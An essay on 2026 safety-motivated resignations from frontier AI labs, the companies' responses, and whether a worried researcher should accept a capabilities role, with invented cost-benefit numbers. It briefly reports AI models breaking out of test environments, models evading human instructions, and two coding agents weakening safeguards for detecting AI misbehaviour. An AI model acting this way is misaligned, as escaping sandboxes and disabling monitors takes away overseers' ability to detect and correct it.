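On 8 September Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He said that it and OpenAI were both "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not understood the stakes, whereas people at Anthropic understood them but believed they had to reach superintelligence first because nobody else would act responsibly. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that he also asked other researchers to think twice about their work and suggested that they might demand "different conditions".

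Coxon gave up all his Anthropic equity by leaving when he did, but Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he kept a financial stake in the industry through his OpenAI shares. He predicted that the race would lead Anthropic to cut corners, but told Axios that he had not seen it compromise safety to stay ahead of its rivals.

The posts had more than 115 million views by the next day. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives 6.1 million for Leike's similar post in 2024, and about a million for one by Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026 warning that "the world is in peril". Views don't measure how many people saw a post, because one person can see it several times, but the difference is still very large.

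Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent, and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more worried. According to Nolan, Marks said companies carried on because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Singularity Paradox* lists Jason Wolfe of OpenAI among others who made similar statements.

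These replies made Coxon's warning much harder to dismiss as the opinion of someone who hadn't fitted in after four months, because Hubinger and Marks still depended on Anthropic for their jobs and had far more experience of its safety work. But they could confirm only what people there believed, not whether it was correct.

An Anthropic spokesperson answered that the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. The company pointed to its tests for dangerous abilities and to its scaling policy, from which it had removed the promise to pause unilaterally.

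### Benton, Robinson and the New York Magazine interviews

Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks before Coxon and was on his way to METR, the independent evaluator. He had planned to explain his decision eventually, but Coxon's resignation prompted him to write about it that week. Few others have said that someone else's exit led them to speak. Benton called for companies to disclose how fast their models are improving, report near-misses as well as accidents, and submit to outside checks. He added that companies that agreed to slow down together could face antitrust lawsuits, so even willing companies needed legal protection. His move gave METR a researcher with inside knowledge of Anthropic.

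David Robinson left OpenAI more because of how the company worked than because of a forecast. He had spent three and a half years there, led the writing of its safety framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 major releases. In an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October, he criticised a culture of constant sprints, in which the company releases a model and then finds and fixes its problems. He thought AI companies should work more like nuclear power stations or busy airports, where one person's mistake doesn't cause a disaster. He and his colleagues went from one release to the next with little time to consider such a change. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026).

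Two days after Robinson's essay, New York Magazine published interviews with eight people who had left OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, including Coxon, Kokotajlo and Wu. Their reasons varied more than the coverage of Coxon suggested. Some feared losing control of AI, and some objected to military work. Pamela Mishkin, who had led economic research at OpenAI, was concerned with how AI would affect jobs. Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, had founded AVERI to audit AI companies because he didn't think they should evaluate themselves.

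Kokotajlo told the magazine that OpenAI's leaders were good at listening to everyone, agreeing and then doing nothing. He used the phrase "moral debt" for the companies' habit of justifying present risks by the good they will do once they are powerful. Such a company can always put off doing that good while it still has a competitor. His point resembles Thomson's effectiveness trap, except that a whole company, rather than one official, is saving its influence for later.

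### What the companies did next

Several of the steps that followed Coxon's resignation were already under way when Coxon resigned. The dates come partly from the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*, which covered events every two weeks.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June | Anthropic proposes that the AI industry slow down collectively |
| July | OpenAI and Anthropic disclose that models broke out of test environments; more than 1,100 employees of AI companies ask for ways to pace development |
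| 28 August | OpenAI starts training a model more powerful than any it has released |
| 6 or 7 September | OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says he expects developers to slow down voluntarily |
| 8 September | Coxon resigns |
| 12 September | Axios reports Amodei's first essay calling for a slowdown |
| By 13 October | Six AI companies sign an accord with the White House |
| 19 November | Anthropic's shares begin trading |
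| 30 November | Amodei announces a delay in training |

In his September essay, Amodei promised to give outside evaluators access like that of employees, and Anthropic has since begun working with them. The White House accord recommended similar steps for the industry. On 30 November, Amodei said that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to make later models more capable. Zarkesh reports that the company also moved a substantial number of researchers from capabilities to safety.

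Amodei announced a six-week pause in pretraining at Anthropic (StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He called six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were 12 weeks, the delay would use up half of it. On the forum LessWrong, where StanislavKrym posted the announcement, one commenter asked whether it was a real pause. Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and be using its computers for later stages of training anyway. To check, outsiders would need records of what the computers did in those weeks.

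### Whether Coxon caused it

Amodei's first essay appeared four days after Coxon's resignation, so the resignation may have influenced its timing, but the essay's main idea was older. Anthropic had proposed a collective slowdown in June, and more than 1,000 employees had asked for something similar in July. After models broke out of their test environments that month, both companies paused some of their tests, and Anthropic said it would put safety before speed when the two conflicted. The earlier proposals and these responses would have happened without Coxon.

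The training delay is even harder to attribute to him, because Amodei announced it almost three months later. Amodei said it was not a response to any particular incident and that Anthropic wanted to hold itself to a higher standard. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) attributes the growing pressure on AI companies to models that seemed to evade human instructions. A general loss of confidence after those incidents could have contributed to the delay even if no single incident caused it.

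Sharma resigned from the same company in February with a similar warning, but drew far less response. Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026) quotes him as saying that his team faced constant pressure "to set aside what matters most". A public resignation from Anthropic was not enough by itself. By September, the July incidents had happened, colleagues still at Anthropic backed the warning, and the public had turned against data centres. Lichtenberg cites polls in which at least 71 per cent of Americans opposed having one built nearby. He also suggests that the posts may have spread partly because they were already spreading, since people often take repetition as a sign of truth. This could happen as easily with a correct warning as with a false one.

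Coxon's clearest effect was on politicians. Within about two days, the Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development, though he had already been working on limits. The White House was resisting restrictions on AI in early September, yet six companies had signed its accord by mid-October. Coxon's warning may have helped change the administration's position, but the July incidents and the approaching midterm elections may have helped too.

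Despite the publicity, Anthropic raised $81 billion ten weeks after Coxon resigned, in the largest stock market flotation on record. Investors either didn't believe the warning or thought the company would be worth owning anyway.

### Numbers that are missing

None of the companies has published how many people leave over safety, how many candidates turn down offers for that reason, or how the size of its safety teams has changed each year. Zarkesh writes that "not many people leave Anthropic", but gives no figure. If he is right, Coxon's departure was unusual, and most of the worried employees who agreed with him are still at Anthropic.

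Moral resignations would be hard to detect in ordinary turnover figures. A company with 5,000 employees and annual turnover of 10 per cent loses about 125 people a quarter, so ten additional resignations would be within the normal variation between quarters. The share of job offers that candidates decline would be more informative, especially for pretraining teams, if the companies recorded it before and after September 2026.

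### Claims about internal culture

The New York Magazine interviews included only former employees, and people who leave in protest are the ones who liked a company's culture least. Some of these former employees' claims are supported by published documents or by people who stayed.

| Claim | Former employees who make it | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's staff think AI could kill everyone | Coxon, Benton | Hubinger and Marks agreed while employed there |
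| Fear of worse competitors keeps Anthropic racing | Coxon, Zarkesh, Wu | Marks says much the same of AI companies in general |
| Anthropic weakened its promise to pause | Zarkesh | The published policy; Amodei says the company needed flexibility |
| Anthropic is too suspicious of OpenAI | Coxon, Zarkesh, Wu | None beyond their accounts |
| OpenAI's managers listened to safety concerns but did not act | Kokotajlo | None beyond his account, though Leike made a related complaint |
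| Constant releases left OpenAI's safety staff no time for deeper changes | Robinson | None beyond his account; OpenAI says it slows down when necessary |

Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) talked to dozens of people inside Anthropic and OpenAI over several months and found them increasingly frightened. Their article, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, adds to the evidence for the first claim.

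Former employees also describe strong pressure to agree at Anthropic. Zarkesh remembers calling the culture a "hive mind" while he worked there. Coxon told New York Magazine that staff called themselves ants and would readily move to duller, lower-status jobs if the mission required it. But he also said they argued a great deal and wrote essays disagreeing with one another. Hubinger publicly contradicted Anthropic's reassuring tone and kept his job. A company can tolerate open argument about whether AI will kill everyone while its staff rarely question whether their company should be the one to build it. Zarkesh says he recognised the extent of his motivated reasoning only after he left, so current employees may be unable to confirm or refute his account.

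## What this implies for a researcher offered an AI capabilities role

Job candidates have to decide without knowing how many others refuse, or what difference their refusals make. Suppose a researcher who fears that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe is offered a capabilities role at a frontier AI company, working on pretraining, the work that Coxon gave up. She has read Bengio's appeal to leave such companies and Carlsmith's reasons for joining one. But Carlsmith was going to help write the document that guides Claude's conduct, so his reasons don't automatically apply to her.

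### Why arguments for safety roles don't carry over

Being better than the next candidate is normally a good reason to take a job, and in a safety role it means reducing the risk by more. But in a capabilities role, a researcher's extra skill helps the company build powerful models sooner, which she thinks is dangerous.

Her case for accepting therefore has to rest on what the role might let her do besides the work itself, such as argue for caution, become senior enough to affect decisions, or learn things that would help her do safety research later. Those hopes may be reasonable, but she could pursue all of them in a safety role too.

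Job titles don't always show whether a role involves safety or capabilities work. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Many people consider it a safety technique, but it also made models more useful and arguably sped up the field. 80,000 Hours has also heard of companies encouraging applicants for safety roles to try out for other jobs.

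### Career advice and its critics

80,000 Hours based its advice about working at AI companies on three surveys of people it considers experts, and last revised it substantially in August 2024. It thinks some jobs there in safety research, governance and information security are among the best anywhere for reducing the risk from AI. But it says the vast majority of jobs there, including those in marketing, fundraising and personnel, mainly help the company succeed and speed up AI progress. It recommends avoiding these unless the candidate greatly trusts the company's leaders.

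Its rule of thumb is to avoid work "where a primary effect is to accelerate progress to transformative AI". Building larger models with more data and computing power probably speeds up that progress the most, while fine-tuning finished models and building applications speed it up less. The pretraining offer is therefore close to a central example of the work the rule covers.

80,000 Hours allows exceptions. If computer chips keep accumulating during a slowdown, progress might later resume at a more dangerous speed. A fast-moving, unusually responsible company might also keep less careful ones from taking the lead. A candidate who accepts either argument could see capabilities work as good in itself, although she would have to identify such a company for the second to apply.

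The article's view on replaceability is much the same as 80,000 Hours' view in 2015. It adds that high salaries and fast hiring suggest the companies are short of talent, and that there is a strong common-sense case against doing harmful work even if someone else would do it.

One anonymous expert consulted by 80,000 Hours was more favourable to capabilities jobs. The expert argued that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a major AI conference, in 2021, so one more researcher adds only a six-thousandth to the field, while the experience could make that researcher far more useful to AI safety. 80,000 Hours is wary of this reasoning because people can use it to justify unethical acts. The comparison with a conference is also doubtful for someone joining a frontier pretraining team, which is much smaller. And Glover's bandit example shows that a small share of a large harm still matters.

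Some critics think this advice is too permissive. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, advises against working at any frontier company. It argues that the companies' main output is research that brings superhuman machines closer, and that none of them is on track to make such machines safe. If so, the exception for a responsible company never applies. This is a strong argument against taking a pretraining job, but a weaker one against taking a job counteracting the company's main effect.

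Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that effective altruism, the movement from which 80,000 Hours grew, has become too close to AI companies. 80,000 Hours discloses that Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, co-founded its largest funder. This connection is a reason to examine 80,000 Hours' favourable view of safety roles, but it can't easily explain why the organisation warns against most of the jobs these companies offer.

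### A comparison with numbers

Refusing does more good than accepting if

harm avoided after replacement + signal sent + value of the alternative job > influence given up

Influence here includes anything she would do more carefully than a less worried replacement. To compare the terms, we can count the harm from one year of a specialist's capabilities work as 100 units. All the numbers below are invented.

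This estimate for a quiet refusal assumes that the job stays empty one time in five, and that a replacement would otherwise do 90 units of harm, compared with the researcher's 100. The average harm avoided is 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 10, or 28 units. Nobody hears of the refusal, so it sends no signal. She takes a job at an independent evaluator such as METR, as Benton did, and does 15 units more good there than the next candidate would have. She also gives up a 2 per cent chance of changing a decision worth 1,000 units inside the company, an average loss of 20 units.

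For the public refusal, suppose that only 200 specialists have a skill the companies need, and 40 of them refuse to use it for a year. Their work that year would have done 4,000 units of harm, but the companies make up half of it by retraining other engineers. The refusal has a 5 per cent chance of causing a six-month slowdown across the industry, which would prevent 10,000 units of harm. If the 40 had stayed and organised, their chance of winning the same slowdown would have been 20 per cent.

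| | Quiet refusal by one researcher | Public refusal by 40 of 200 specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Harm avoided after replacement | 28 | 2,000 |
| Signal sent | 0 | 500 |
| Value of the alternative jobs | 15 | 600 |
| Total for refusing | 43 | 3,100 |
| Influence given up | 20 | 2,000 |

Refusing does more good in both cases, but different unknowns could reverse each result. For the quiet refusal, the result depends mainly on how much influence the researcher would have inside the company. Refusing still does more good if the company always finds a replacement (25 units to 20) or if her alternative job is worthless (28 to 20). But if her chance of changing the decision is 5 per cent instead of 2, refusing gives up 50 units and she should accept; the break-even point is 4.3 per cent. Exxon's climate scientists and the hundreds of Google employees who opposed the Pentagon contract had little effect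 on their companies' decisions, so a new recruit should probably assume that her own chance is low.

The case for public refusal depends most on how much of the lost work the companies can make up. Refusing wins even without any signal if they make up half, but at 80 per cent the harm avoided falls to 800 units and staying wins by 2,000 to 1,900. A strong public reaction could still make refusing the better choice at 80 per cent. With a 15 per cent chance of a slowdown, it would win by 2,900 to 2,000.

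Both results assume that slower progress is safer. Someone who thinks the world is better off with her employer in the lead would count some of the avoided harm as a loss. A researcher who refuses quietly gives up almost nothing by also telling the recruiter why, and doing so sends a small signal. If Amodei is right about how companies react when candidates explain their choices, her explanation might influence the company more than she would have as a junior employee.

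### How AI companies differ from older industries

AI companies draw on a smaller pool of talent than oil companies, which could retrain engineers from other fields, or Star Wars contractors, which could manage without most physics professors. Wiblin (2026) estimates in *Feel powerless about AI risk?* that only a few thousand people have the know-how to pursue superintelligent AI. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that competition for the very best has driven pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars.

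Capabilities researchers can sometimes influence their employers. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. Employees told Axios that they had also helped move the company from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. OpenAI attributes its positions to what it sees in its own technology, and Curi notes that executives were also adapting to a public backlash. The researchers involved had stayed at the company and were already valuable to it. A star researcher who accepts an offer could expect similar influence, but her refusal would also deprive the company of more. Both effects would be smaller for a recent graduate.

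High pay makes a public refusal a costlier signal, but it also strengthens MacAskill's argument for taking a harmful job and donating the salary. If the quiet refuser would have donated enough to fund three safety researchers, each worth 10 units, accepting would come out ahead, 50 units to 43. That assumes she would donate the money and that safety organisations couldn't hire those researchers without it. 80,000 Hours warns that pay and shares that reward staying can keep employees in a job after they think they should leave.

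Competition between companies limits what any one refusal can do. If a researcher declines one frontier company's offer and joins another, the first is weaker, but the industry has lost nobody. The employees who signed the July 2026 letter on pacing AI development acknowledged that no company could realistically slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by refusing to cooperate, although both would be better off if they cooperated. To slow the industry, she would have to refuse every frontier company, though refusing only the least careful ones may still reward better behaviour.

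Many people who already work at AI companies share her fears. Fortune (2026) reports that more than 1,200 employees, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, signed the letter, which asked the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI down if necessary. If hundreds of worried people already work at the company, one more will probably add little, so she gives up less influence by refusing than she would at a company with no dissenters.

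The signatures don't show how many employees would stop work. On the day the letter appeared, akrolsmir's copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) had 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. Nearly a quarter of the signers withheld their names, even though a chief executive had signed the letter. Some may have had other reasons for privacy, but this suggests that many worried employees are far from ready to refuse publicly.

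### Whether withheld labour is losing its force

AI systems now do some of the research that someone would withhold by refusing the role. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 18 November 2026, estimates how often the company's agents finish, without human help, the tasks that researchers give them.

| Time the task would take a person | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
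| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

If AI keeps taking on more research work, companies will be able to make up more of the work that people refuse to do. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day in October. At Anthropic, Claude led 26 per cent of AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Leading meant completing most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervised. In *Import AI 455*, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) put the chance that AI research will need no humans by the end of 2028 at more than 60 per cent. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

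There is also a good case that researchers still have leverage. The success rates cover only tasks that people chose to delegate, and OpenAI warned that part of the increase may come from better choices about what to delegate. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives an estimated success rate of 79 per cent for monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models for users. Earlier in the year, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

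Running time is a poor measure of how many people the agents could replace. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* describes people deciding what to do while several agents work on limited parts of it. Researchers whom OpenAI interviewed complained of the agents' poor judgement and said that the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed came from people. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI says "humans are still central to AI development". But the interviewed researchers also said that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights for the later GPT-6.2 Astra, and one had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

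OpenAI also asked 101 people what they would give up to keep frontier agents for three months. The median answer was 40 per cent of their team's headcount, which implies that six people with agents are worth about as much as ten without. On that estimate, a company could lose four in ten researchers and still work as fast as it did before it had agents. But its rivals have agents too, so it would fall behind any company that kept its staff. Automation may therefore make refusal less effective at slowing the whole field before it weakens employees' bargaining power with their own company.

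How companies use the extra capacity also matters. If agents did a quarter of the work of 200 specialists and the companies wanted no more research than before, they would need only 150 people, so losing 40 would not slow them down. But companies in a race have good reason to keep all 200 and do more research. The pay of top researchers and OpenAI's recent hiring suggest that the companies still want more people.

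As agents take over routine work, leverage will probably become concentrated among the few people with the best ideas. But they are also likely to have the most valuable shares, and Google's senior researchers mostly declined to use their influence over the Pentagon contract. Automation could also remove the engineers who watch training runs and might object if they noticed something alarming. Agents may not provide the same check, since OpenAI disclosed in October that two of its coding agents had weakened safeguards for detecting bad behaviour by AI.

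These trends make it risky to take a capabilities role now in the hope of gaining influence later. If Clark is right, a junior researcher who needs five years to become senior will get there after her labour has stopped mattering, and her capabilities work will have helped to make that happen sooner.

### Options between accepting and refusing

She could accept the role and write down in advance what would make her leave. 80,000 Hours advises employees to be ready to quit and to keep asking themselves whether they could. Specific conditions are harder to explain away than a general intention to leave if things go wrong. She might decide to resign if the company releases a model without the safeguards its own policy requires, or if it forbids her to discuss risks with outside researchers.

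A researcher who lists her conditions for taking the job should write down each safeguard itself rather than the name of a policy, because companies can rewrite their policies, as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to pause. If another team secretly does work that breaks a condition, she may never find out. The list puts no pressure on the company if she keeps it private. Telling her manager about it would, but the company could then withdraw the offer or keep her away from sensitive projects.

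A conditional pledge is meant to remove the danger of acting alone. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes that if "at least N employees from each of the frontier AI labs internationally sign", each signer will stop advancing AI models for at least K months. Signers could take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research. In Granovetter's terms, people could reveal their thresholds before anyone has to go first. Even if too few people signed to trigger it, the pledge would show how many researchers say they would make a sacrifice.

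Requiring every company to take part is also the pledge's main weakness. If N is 50 and six companies have 200 signers each but the seventh has 49, nobody has to stop. A smaller N would be easier to reach, but the companies could more easily work around the missing people. Leaving out the companies least likely to join would let them catch up during the pause. Organisers would also have to check that anonymous signers work where they say they do. Employees on work visas could lose the right to stay in the country if their employer dismissed them.

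In autumn 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman for alleged dishonesty, employees collectively threatened to leave, and he regained control and replaced the board. But Altman appeared willing to take the staff to Microsoft, so they had another employer to go to. Researchers who walked out to slow AI development would be less likely to find a rival company willing to pay them to do that.

Refusing particular tasks is easier than organising a walkout. A researcher could agree to fine-tune models but not to make them larger, following the distinction 80,000 Hours draws. But her manager could give the refused work to a colleague or, increasingly, to an AI agent, and better fine-tuning also makes products more profitable, which can pay for larger models. Moving to a safety team would change more of what she does. Such transfers are possible. OpenAI's measure of effort on safety and alignment rose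 by 77 per cent between January and September 2026, partly because staff moved into that work.

Whatever she chooses, she can keep her finances independent of the company, as Carlsmith planned. Keeping shares after she leaves could still create a problem, because governments and independent evaluators may worry about hiring someone with a stake in a company they oversee. Financial independence also won't help if she gradually comes to share her colleagues' views and no longer wants to leave. 80,000 Hours therefore gives priority to staying in close contact with other people who work on reducing catastrophic risks, and warns against talking only to people whose incomes depend on the company's success.
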